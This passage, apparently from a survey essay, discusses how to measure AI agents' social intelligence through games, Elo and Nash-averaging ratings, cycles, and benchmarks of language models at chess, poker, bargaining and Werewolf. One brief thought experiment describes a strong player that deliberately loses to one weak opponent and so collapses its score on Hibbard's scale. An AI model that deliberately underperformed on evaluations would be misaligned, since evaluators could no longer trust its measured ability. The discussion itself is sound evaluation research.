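A social test should also reward agents for *anticipating* others. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo estimate this in competitive games by taking an agent's average reward against an opponent, subtracting its average against a random player, and halving the result. On this measure, B scores 0.4 against the opponent that plays runs of ten and −0.5 against the one that alternates. For teammates, they compare how two agents do together with how each does with a random partner.

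They call this measure only an approximation, and it can give a high value to an agent that anticipates nothing. If A always plays the same move and that move happens to beat an opponent that always plays heads, A wins every round and gets 0.5, the highest possible value in matching pennies. The measure can't distinguish this luck from good prediction.

Other properties concern the quality of the test:

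- *Discrimination* means that different agents get different results.
- *Validity* means that the test measures all of social intelligence and nothing else.
- *Reliability* means that a finite test gives a score close to the one in the full definition.
- *Efficiency* is reliability relative to the time the test takes.
- *Symmetry* means that an agent's results don't depend on which place it takes, so the examiner has to test only one.

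### Five games compared

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo assessed five well-known games and judged that none is a valid test of social intelligence on its own. They proved many properties of the simpler games and made informal estimates for Pac-Man and RoboCup, a football competition for robots. In their version of predator-prey, three predators have six moves to catch one prey on a grid of 16 cells.

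| Game | Symmetric | Reliable | Efficient | Why it isn't valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | No | No | Yes | It involves only competition |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes | It has no teammates |
| Predator-prey | No | No | Yes | Well-coordinated predators always win |
| Pac-Man | No | No | No | Capable ghosts always win |
| RoboCup | No | No | No | It also tests skills such as predicting the ball's path |

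All but Pac-Man have bounded rewards. Pac-Man's score can keep growing as the player clears more levels.

The verdict on matching pennies is debatable. Hibbard had proposed the game as an intelligence test in its own right, and in a 2011 tournament only programs that found patterns in their opponents' play did better than chance. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo reply that a program built only for this game might beat people without being intelligent in any other way. They also call the game unreliable because every agent gets the same result against a random player. That seems to be a failure to distinguish between agents, since a test against a random player would reliably give them all a score near 0.

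In all five games, the social element disappears if every agent in the pool behaves identically. The agent being tested then has nothing to adapt to, and both action and reward dependency are zero.

In some games, the examiner can choose a pool of opponents that makes every agent's reward depend on which one it faces. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pool needs only one opponent that always cooperates and one that always defects. With the payoffs used earlier, any agent earns at least 3 per round against the cooperator and at most 1 against the defector. No pool can guarantee such a difference in matching pennies, because an agent that tosses a coin averages 0 against every opponent.

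But a large reward dependency doesn't show that the test rewards understanding others. Always defecting is the best response to both of these opponents, so if the pool contained only these two, an agent that ignores everyone would get the highest score.

The prisoner's dilemma is also the only one of the five in which the players' behaviour determines how far their interests conflict. Matching pennies is always zero-sum, and in the other three games, team membership fixes who shares rewards. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo recommend that future tests have at least two teams with at least two agents each, varied spaces to move in, and ways for agents to limit each other's actions. They also advise against games with an easy equilibrium, because all capable agents would find it and get the same score.

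### Can a relative score measure an agent?

When the examiner added an opponent to the matching pennies test, B's score rose from −0.1 to 0.23, although B hadn't changed. This suggests that the score isn't a property of B. Insa Cabrera (2016), in *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence*, accepts that social intelligence is a "relative property" that nobody can define without specifying the other agents. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, valued Υ partly because it doesn't depend on how other agents perform.

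Defenders of the social definition can reply that Υ is relative too, because it depends on the reference machine, as Hibbard's construction showed. Once the machine is fixed, an agent's Υ depends only on the agent. Likewise, once the examiner has fixed the games, the pool and the weights, an agent's social intelligence depends only on how that agent behaves.

Unlike an IQ score, an agent's score doesn't depend on who else takes the test, because the agents being tested don't have to be in the pool of opponents and teammates. Scores change only if the examiner adds an agent to the pool or uses a pool that evolves, as the Darwin-Wallace distribution does.

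This reply answers the claim that a relative score can't describe an agent, but it doesn't show which pool to use. The two definitions are also relative to different degrees. Changing the reference machine can raise or lower an environment's weight in Υ by at most a fixed factor, so every computable opponent keeps some weight, whereas the examiner of a social test can leave an opponent out entirely. In practice, though, the fixed factor can be so large that Υ offers little more protection against this.

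If one agent does better than another in every game, in every position and with every line-up of opponents and teammates, it ranks higher whatever the weights. But this rarely happens when the pool is large. In matching pennies, for example, every deterministic player loses every round to an opponent that predicts its moves, and wins every round against some other opponent. A coin tosser breaks even on average against both, so neither player ranks above the other for every choice of weights.

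### Intelligence as a property of agent and context

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and argue that intelligence never belongs to an agent alone. They define it as a disposition to perform tasks, which belongs to the agent together with its context, including any other agents. On their view, "A is intelligent" is short for "A in context X is intelligent".

Barack and Jaegle's main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who is looking for a museum in Manhattan. He finds it easily with a notebook, and he still gets there eventually without it because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. In a forest, without his phone, a man with the same condition can't find his way back to his car. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, none of which can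 light a bulb without the others.

They consider the objection that needing something doesn't make it part of the system. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They answer by excluding anything needed for every type of task. Otto needs oxygen for everything he does, so it isn't part of the system that navigates, but the notebook and the street grid are. They admit that this rule won't settle every case.

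Applied to games, the rule has the strange result that a chess player's opponent is part of the system that is good at chess, because the player needs an opponent to play chess but not to do arithmetic. It seems more natural to say that the skill belongs to the player but is relative to the opponent, just as a key can open a particular lock without the lock being part of the key. On either description, B averages 0.8 against the opponent that plays runs of ten, so the choice between them doesn't affect any prediction.

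Barack and Jaegle regard maximising a weighted average, including Legg and Hutter's, as one particular task. Suppose one agent scores 1 and 0 on two tests, and another scores 0.5 on both. They count as equally intelligent only if the tests have equal weight, and nothing about the agents requires that. On this view, Υ and Υ_soc can both be useful measures of performance, but neither measures intelligence in general.

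They say that some features of a context can vary while others stay fixed, like the variables and parameters of a curve. Without this distinction, their view might rule out all comparisons, since Otto in the morning is in a slightly different context from Otto in the evening. But they don't say which features belong in which group. The social definition gives one answer for games. The examiner fixes the set of games, the pool and the weights, while the opponents vary from match to match. Two scores are then comparable if they come from the same games, pool and weights.

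This conflicts with another of Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's recommendations, which is to start each agent with weak opponents and move to stronger ones as its ability becomes clearer. Agents of different ability would then face different opponents, so an average of 0.3 against beginners might reflect less skill than an average of 0.1 against experts.

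## Ranking agents by their results against one another

Instead of averaging an agent's results, an examiner can report the hardest level of opponents that the agent can beat. Hibbard proposed a measure of this kind in 2011. The agent plays the matcher in matching pennies against programs that play the mismatcher, and the levels depend on how much computing time those programs use. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, define it as follows:

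1. List a large class of functions g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, which will serve as time limits. Let f_m(n) be the largest value that any of the first m functions reaches up to n.
2. Level m contains every mismatcher program that, from some round on, always chooses its move in fewer than f_m(n) steps, where n is the number of rounds already played.
3. The agent beats an opponent if, from some round on, it predicts every move correctly.
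4. The agent's score is the highest m for which it beats every opponent in level m.

The weights in Υ must shrink towards zero as environments get more complex. Hibbard's levels have no weights, so a loss to an opponent with a very long program limits the score as much as a loss to a simple one. The agent can also take any amount of time to learn, because only its eventual results count.

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) describes, for every level, a matcher that beats every opponent in that level. Before each move, the matcher runs a growing list of programs, discards those that are too slow or disagree with the opponent's moves so far, and plays what the first remaining program would play. Each mistake rules out the program that caused it, so once the list includes the opponent's own program, the matcher can make only finitely many more mistakes.

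The same method works for a mismatcher, so a player with enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents always wins. Hibbard therefore sees the game as an arms race for computing resources. He also ran experiments with programs that recorded their opponents' habits in tables. Winning enlarged a player's table and losing shrank it. One player ended up with all the resources over a broad range of settings, though frequent random moves could prevent this.

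Because of this arms race, the score is little guide to how a matcher performs against its peers. The matcher's own evader always beats it and needs only slightly more computing time. That evader can't be in any level the matcher has passed, so passing a level shows, roughly, only that the matcher beats opponents with less computing time than its own.

The measure also covers just one skill. Alexander and Hibbard suggest testing a general AI system by telling it to play the game, but they accept that a very intelligent system might be poor at predicting sequences. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the test useless for players with truly random bits, since any such player can win half its rounds against anyone. Alexander and Hibbard's definition allows only deterministic programs, so it excludes random play, which is the game's equilibrium strategy.

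The score is also fragile because a player must beat *every* opponent in a level. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagine a very strong player that deliberately loses whenever it recognises one particular opponent from the lowest level. This player drops to the bottom of the scale, below players with far worse average results. The researchers say people could end up there for similar reasons. They conclude that average results are more meaningful and suggest using something like chess's Elo ratings.

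### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo's system gives each player a rating r and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. The probability that player i beats player j is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

If a draw counts as half a win, a player's expected score per game is 50% against an opponent with an equal rating, 76% with a lead of 200 points and 91% with a lead of 400. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) lists chess ratings for 39 language models. Gemini 4 Carbon is 333 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which gives it an expected score of 87% against that model.

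After each match, a player's rating changes by K × (result − predicted probability of winning), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is often 16 or 32. If K is 32, a player who wins as a 400-point underdog gains 29 points, while the favourite would have gained 3 by winning. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that if all players meet equally often, the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

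Elo raises an agent's rating more for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one, so it can compare agents that have faced different opponents. But its predictions can all be right only if the odds multiply. If A's odds of beating B are 2 to 1, and B's odds of beating C are 3 to 1, then A's odds of beating C must be 6 to 1.

### When results form a cycle

Suppose three players always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. Each always beats one opponent and loses to the other. They have equal numbers of wins, so Elo gives them equal ratings and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any match, although the winner of every match is certain.

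If another player who always plays scissors joins, rock wins two of its three matches, paper wins one, and each scissors player gets one and a half, counting their draw as half a win. Rock's Elo rating is then about 92 points above scissors and 183 above paper. Those ratings imply that paper has a 26% chance of beating rock, though paper always wins that match. Balduzzi and colleagues use a nearly identical example, and point out that anyone can inflate an agent's rating by entering many copies of an opponent it beats.

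Matching pennies can break the ordering as well. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe three simple players who take turns as matcher and mismatcher. Each guesses its opponent's next move, then plays that move as matcher or the opposite as mismatcher:

- *The constant player* always guesses heads.
- *The repeat player* guesses that its opponent will keep playing its opening move.
- *The switch player* guesses that its opponent will keep playing the opposite of its opening move.

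In the long run, the repeat player beats the constant player, and the constant player beats the switch player. But the repeat player only draws with the switch player, because whichever one plays the mismatcher wins.

Stronger programs have the same problem. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a network that evaluates positions and the other with one that suggests moves.

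| Match | Elo's prediction for the first player | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating version against suggesting version | 41% | 70% |
| Suggesting version against Zen | 67% | 100% |
| Evaluating version against Zen | 58% | 40% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a multidimensional Elo that gives each player two extra numbers, a and b, and adds aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ to the difference between the ratings. The added term lets a player be strong against one opponent but not against everyone. For the same three matches, the predicted win probabilities are 72%, 98% and 46%, so the favourite is correct in each.

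### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a way to stop copies from affecting the scores:

1. For each pair of agents, take the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. An even match gives 0, and a 99% chance of winning gives about 4.6.
2. Imagine two managers who each choose an agent without knowing the other's choice. Each manager's payoff is the log-odds that its own agent wins.
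3. Find the managers' Nash equilibrium. If there are several, use the one that spreads the choices most evenly.
4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against an agent drawn from that equilibrium.

In a game of rock-paper-scissors where each agent beats one of the others 99% of the time, the managers choose each agent a third of the time, and all three score 0. If an identical scissors player is added, the two split that third, so each is chosen a sixth of the time and every score stays at 0. A manager who chose scissors more often just because there were two of them would lose on average to one who chose rock.

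If one agent beats all the others, both managers always choose it, so the other agents' scores depend only on how they do against it. Scores can therefore change abruptly. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, A beats B, B beats C, and C narrowly beats A, and all three score 0. If A improves just enough to beat C, B's score falls to about −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of beating A, even though B's results have hardly changed.

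The method can also compare agents on tasks. One manager chooses an agent, and the other chooses a task that is hard for agents. The method could replace the simplicity weights in Υ, which Balduzzi and colleagues suspect favour the simplest tasks too heavily. They tried it on published results for 20 agents, including a human baseline, in 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs had appeared superhuman on this set because it contained too many games that suited programs.

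*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks even when others have plenty of data. An evaluator also can't give extra weight to the tasks that matter most. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that the method takes control away from the user, and that its results are only as good as the selection of agents and tasks.

### Evolution, exploitability and votes

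α-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, scores agents by how common they would be in an evolving population. In a simplified version, everyone in the population starts as a copy of the same agent. Now and then a random newcomer arrives, and it takes over if it beats the residents. An agent's score is the share of time for which it makes up the population in the long run.

α-Rank can represent a cycle as a tie, but copies of an agent can still change the scores. In rock-paper-scissors, it gives rock, paper and scissors a third each. If there are two scissors players, rock gets 40% and paper and the two scissors players get 20% each, because a newcomer that beats paper now arrives twice as often.

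An agent's *exploitability* is how much more an opponent can gain by playing the best response to it than the opponent would get under equilibrium play. In rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. A player who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 1/4, and one who plays all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

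A strategy that nobody can exploit can still rank low on average results. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs and a penalty for choosing the same move as the opponent. The paper adds a fourth option, which picks among the three moves at random in their equilibrium proportions. This is the only option that nobody can exploit, but it comes third out of four by average payoff.

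*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) uses a player's regret for games that aren't zero-sum. Regret is the most a player could gain by changing its strategy while everyone else kept theirs. Low regret doesn't necessarily mean a good result. Two players who both defect in a single prisoner's dilemma have no regret, but each earns 1 when they could have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

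Voting rules treat each task or set of matches as a ballot that ranks the agents. Copeland's rule counts how many others an agent beats by majority. Ranked Pairs accepts the pairwise victories one at a time, starting with the most decisive, and skips any that would complete a cycle. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes another method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, whose best solution always puts an agent first if it beats every other agent by majority. Votes avoid having to put scores from different tasks on a common scale, but as Marris and colleagues point out, they discard the size of each victory.

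These methods can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 51% | 74% | 25% |
| Elo, with A set to 0 | 0 | 120 | −136 |
| Nash averaging | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| α-Rank, simplified version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Copeland's rule | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploitability within the group | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

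Averages and Elo rank B first because it nearly always beats C. The other methods rank A first because no other agent in the group has an advantage over it. B is the better choice for a league with many weak teams, and A is safer when opponents can choose which agent to send. Nash averaging gives B and C the same score because it counts only their results against A.

### How often real games have cycles

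In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) looked for cycles in nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of these, they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs by varying the amount of search and the random seed. Some of the players were programmed to try to lose.

They then sorted the players into groups, starting with every player that the managers would choose in equilibrium. They removed that group, found the equilibrium among the remaining players to form the next group, and repeated this until no players were left. A large group means that many different players are needed to form an unbeatable mix, which is a sign of cycles.

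The groups were largest at middling levels of skill and smaller towards both ends, so the shape resembles a spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that mediocre players have different styles that beat one another, while the best players have fewer weaknesses to exploit. Very bad players are also alike, because there are few ways to lose to everyone. Some variety remains at the top, even in Go on a 3×3 board. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in real-world data on Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

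Much longer cycles are possible in theory. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that full-sized Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The players in their proof use their first moves to signal an identity number, look up which of them should win, and then play to produce that result. No one plays Go like this, so although the proof shows how complicated the game's possible strategies are, it doesn't establish how often a tournament will produce a cycle.

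The pattern also doesn't hold for every game. In Blotto, where each player secretly divides troops among several battlefields, the groups keep growing as skill increases. A strong Blotto player has to be unpredictable and can't simply look for the best move, as a chess player can. Matching pennies is more like Blotto than chess in this respect. High skill may therefore remove most cycles from chess but not from games where peers have to outguess each other.

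### Language models

Many rankings of language models are based on judged answers instead of games. On Chatbot Arena, for example, users compare two models' answers to a prompt, and the site turns their preferences into ratings. A cycle in these results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, may just mean that the models are good at different things. It doesn't mean that one model has outwitted another, since the models never interact.

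Liu and colleagues compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They treated the evaluation as a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses prompts that separate them. The resulting equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. They then added redundant prompts on which the top model did badly. It had fallen sharply in the Elo ranking by the time they had added 250, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. The top model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the judge, so this is evidence that the method resists redundant prompts, but not that the model deserved first place.

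Marris and colleagues' deviation ratings are also unaffected by duplicates, and work for any number of players with any mix of interests. The method finds a joint plan that gives players as little reason as possible to deviate, then rates each option by what a player would gain or lose by switching to it. Marris and colleagues applied it to 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place because each was particularly good at a different task. Elo and simple averages produced nearly identical ratings, without this tie.

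A ranking can also depend on which opponent the evaluator chooses. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) cites earlier work that found this in AlpacaEval, which compares models with a reference model. If the results were like rock-paper-scissors, paper would come first with rock as the reference, and scissors would come first with paper as the reference.

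One large set of games between models shows less sign of cycles. *Game Arena* (2026) reports 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which a hidden team tries to mislead the other players. The pairwise results for eight models contained no cycles, and Elo, Copeland's rule and Ranked Pairs all gave the same order. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each on average, presumably by chance, since the full data had none. A cycle in a small tournament is therefore weak evidence of a real one.

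A stable ranking can still hide how an agent's results vary by opponent. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models in 18 competitive games and found that the overall Elo order changed little with much less data. In 17 of the games, rankings from resampled data typically had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full ranking, but a model's results still depended on which opponents it faced.

Some researchers therefore use α-Rank alongside or instead of Elo. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses both methods on language-model agents because Elo can't represent a cycle. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) ranks 16 game-playing algorithms by their long-run shares of an evolving population.

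### What one number can represent

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, one number per agent cannot show who wins every match. Ranking A above B and B above C also puts A above C, even though C beats A. A single number can still represent an agent's average result against a particular group or its worst result against any opponent.

This limitation matters most between players of similar strength. When one player is much stronger than another, their ratings usually predict the winner. When their ratings are equal, Elo predicts that each will score 50%, even if one player's style gives it an advantage over the other. Υ has the same limitation, because two agents with equal scores might break even against each other, or one might win every time.

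A table of pairwise results fills this gap, but only for agents that have played each other. Comparing 39 models takes 741 pairings for each two-player game, and adding a new model takes 39 more. The table also provides little information about an opponent with an unfamiliar style, or about how the same agents would do in another game.

Exploitability covers every possible opponent, including those nobody has built. An agent that loses every round of matching pennies to its own evader has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible value, even though these losses hardly lower its Υ. Calculating a best response is usually impractical in large games, so testers have to search for one. If they find an opponent that beats the agent, they have a lower bound on its exploitability, but a failed search doesn't rule out such an opponent.

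Low exploitability isn't the same as ability, either. In matching pennies, every deterministic player has an exploitability of 1, however well it learns. A player that tosses a coin gets the best possible score, 0, even though it can't take advantage of a predictable opponent.

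## Whether general ability predicts performance against others

Υ could give little weight to performance against other minds and still rank agents well, if agents that do well alone also do well with other agents. This is plausible, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but the link between performance alone and performance with others would have to be strong.

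Suppose general and social ability each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. If we pick two agents at random, the probability that the one with more general ability also has more social ability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians.

| Correlation | Chance that the same agent leads on both | Spread in social ability among agents with equal general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 98% |
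| 0.4 | 63% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 31% |

The last column gives the spread as a share of the spread in the whole population. This matters most when comparing peers, who have about the same general ability. Even with a correlation of 0.8, peers would differ in social ability 60% as much as agents in general do, and their general scores would not help predict which of them has more social ability.

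Correlations also shrink when the agents have similar general ability. If r is 0.8 in the whole population, it falls to 0.55 in a group with half the spread in general ability, and to 0.32 in a group with a quarter of the spread. A study that mixes very weak and very strong agents therefore makes a general score look more useful than it would be for predicting contests between agents of similar ability.

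### Social ability in people

Psychologists have found it hard to measure social intelligence separately from other abilities. Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein reviewed the early attempts in 1937 and concluded that the best-known written test largely measured skill with words.

Later tests rely less on reading. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. In *Eyes and IQ*, Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2014) pooled earlier results and found a correlation of 0.24 between scores on this test and intelligence. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two people scores higher on the eyes test only 58% of the time. The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger, because measurement error weakens correlations. If the eyes test had a reliability of 0.6 and the intelligence test 0.9, the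 corrected correlation would be 0.33.

MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) gave 688 students a test of emotional intelligence and tests of reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. They conclude in *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* that emotional intelligence is one of several broad abilities, like visual processing, that sit below general intelligence, so it overlaps with general ability but isn't the same thing.

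Nobody in these studies had to outwit or cooperate with anyone, though. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) came closer to testing this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They grouped people by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play repeated games within their own group. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate much more. Their advantage was strong when players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss. This is some of the best evidence for a general measure, because the participants faced people of similar ability. But the study compares groups and doesn't show who does best within a group.

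### Do able people make able groups?

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) studied 699 people working in groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first of two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores.

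This factor correlated only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. It correlated 0.26 with the members' average score on the eyes test. In the first study, the groups also played checkers against a computer. The group factor predicted their results (0.52), but the members' own intelligence did not significantly predict them.

Later studies disagree about nearly all of this. In three studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta (*Smart Groups of Smart People*, 2017) found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson (*The Structure of Group Task Performance*, 2017) reanalysed the data behind the group factor and judged the support for it weak. Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley (*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, 2021), pooled 22 studies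 with 5,279 people and found the factor again. They also reported that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skill.

The dispute matters less here than it may seem, because the factor describes a group as a whole. To learn whether a particular person is a good partner, a researcher would have to move that person between groups and see whether each group improved. The researcher also can't tell from a group's high average whether its members understood each other or just divided up the work.

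### Apes and children

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* reports these approximate shares of correct answers:

| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33–36% |

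The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, and the social ones included copying a solution and following a person's gaze. Herrmann and colleagues take the result as evidence that humans evolved special social skills for learning from others in a culture. If so, performance on the physical tasks would be a poor predictor of social ability across species.

But the partner in the social tasks was a human. The children had spent their whole lives with humans, while the apes were dealing with another species. A fairer comparison would also test how well children read a chimpanzee, though even that wouldn't separate inborn skill from practice.

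Vonk, Vincent and O'Connor, in *It's Hard to Be Social Alone*, reject the division between social and physical reasoning. They argue that similar mechanisms underlie both, and that living in large groups has no special influence on how social cognition evolves. In their view, the informative test is transfer, meaning whether an animal can apply what it learned from one kind of problem to another. They want researchers to give matching social and physical tasks to species with different ways of life.

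The two positions are partly compatible, because a single learning mechanism could produce very different scores if an animal has had much more practice with one kind of problem. Vonk and colleagues' position therefore gives a defender of Υ some support, since a good general learner should become good with others given enough experience. But we couldn't infer from this how well the animal does when it first meets a new partner.

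### Current language models in ten games

Language models can play thousands of games under controlled conditions, which people and apes can't. In November 2026, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* reported 147,015 matches between 39 models in ten games. The games include chess, where both players see the whole board, and Bargaining, where two models divide items by exchanging offers and messages. Neither model knows what the items are worth to the other, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

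| Model | Overall rank | Chess | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 26 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 6 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21 | 22 | 6 |

Across all 39 models, the rank correlation between chess and Bargaining is about 0.62. A model that is good at one is usually good at the other, but there are large exceptions. The sample ranges from flagship models to very cheap ones, which should raise the correlation.

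Models with nearly equal overall scores can have different strengths. In the first release of the rankings, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had overall ratings of 247.0 and 243.3, which predicts an almost even contest. But Sol won 118 of their 200 poker matches and also beat Opus 5 in Bargaining, while Opus 5 won every board-game pairing except chess. Two evenly matched players would get a poker result this lopsided only about 1% of the time. However, this pair was picked as an illustration in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, so it may not be typical.

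Some of the difference may be due to how much each model reasoned. Opus 5 used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens (units of text that a model reads and writes) per turn as Sol in the board games it won, and Sol used just over twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. Nobody has reported how they compare when both must do the same amount of reasoning.

Model rankings sometimes carry over between games that have little in common. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf, a hidden-role game, at the start of the year. Newer models have since overtaken both in chess.

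### Progress at poker and Diplomacy

Another test of a link is whether models get better at playing others as their general ability improves. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands of two-player poker against a specialised program that approximates a Nash equilibrium. They corrected the results for luck and measured them in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands.

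GPT-4 lost 136. GPT-4o lost 65, about as much as a player who folds every hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 31, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 and GPT-5.3 lost 16. These models are all out of date now, but the losses shrank greatly in less than three years. By comparison, a strong professional wins about 5 from ordinary opponents.

However, the opponent doesn't adapt, so it can take advantage of blunders but not of predictable play. Provost and colleagues suspect that the models are highly exploitable. For instance, GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only with its best hands, so an observant opponent could infer from a re-raise that it held one. The results show that newer models make fewer costly mistakes, but give little evidence about whether they understand their opponents.

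In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), 17 models played each other at ten-seat tables, for 20,000 hands in total, and could see how the others had behaved earlier in the game. The ranking matched general progress less well. GPT-5.2 came first, but GPT-5.1 finished seven places below its predecessor, GPT-5. The results were very noisy, with one model winning in one seating and going out early in another, so this could easily be chance.

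The trend was clearer in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and betray each other. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France 20 times against the same opponents. Larger models did better on average, and the smallest, with 24 billion parameters, did worst. But between 6% and 14% of orders contained errors, so part of the larger models' advantage may have come from following the rules more reliably.

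### Comparing games with exams

The most direct evidence comes from ranking the same models on games and on tests they take alone. *SocialGym* did this with ten models and six outside benchmarks. One of these, MMLU-Pro, consists of exam questions on many subjects. Its rank correlation with performance was 0.81 in hidden-role games, 0.56 in simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, and about zero in economic games such as bargaining and trading.

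Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. In a sample that small, a true correlation of zero could easily produce an observed one anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6, and an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. The models ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini, and none was near the current frontier. The difference between hidden-role and economic games is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

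The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but ranked first in three games. One of them was the Minority Game, in which players try to choose the less popular option. An unusual or erratic player can do well in that game without understanding the other players.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of dialogue games. Of the ten possible pairs of models, seven were in the same order on the games as on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The number was six for Humanity's Last Exam and five, no better than chance, for BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. It was higher, at eight, for people's preferences in open-ended chat. With so few models, one unusual model can account for much of the disagreement.

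A social contest can also rank two models in the opposite order from a board game. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports 999 games among 49 models, modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven players talk in private, make speeches and vote one another out over five rounds, and the eliminated players choose the winner from the last two. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, where an average player would win about one in seven. GPT-5.2 came second and Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourteenth. Their skill estimates, 3.10 and about 1.1, imply that if one of the two wins a game, there is a 73% chance that it is GPT-5.2. But the chess ratings in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* give Gemini an expected score of 94% against GPT-5.2.

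General ability doesn't guarantee cooperation, even with a copy. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model had to coordinate in one-round games without communicating, knowing that they were copies. In two-player games, many models did better than the Nash equilibrium predicts, especially when they needed to make the same choice. They did much worse in teams. Larger models were not reliably better.

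### When the missing ingredient is skill

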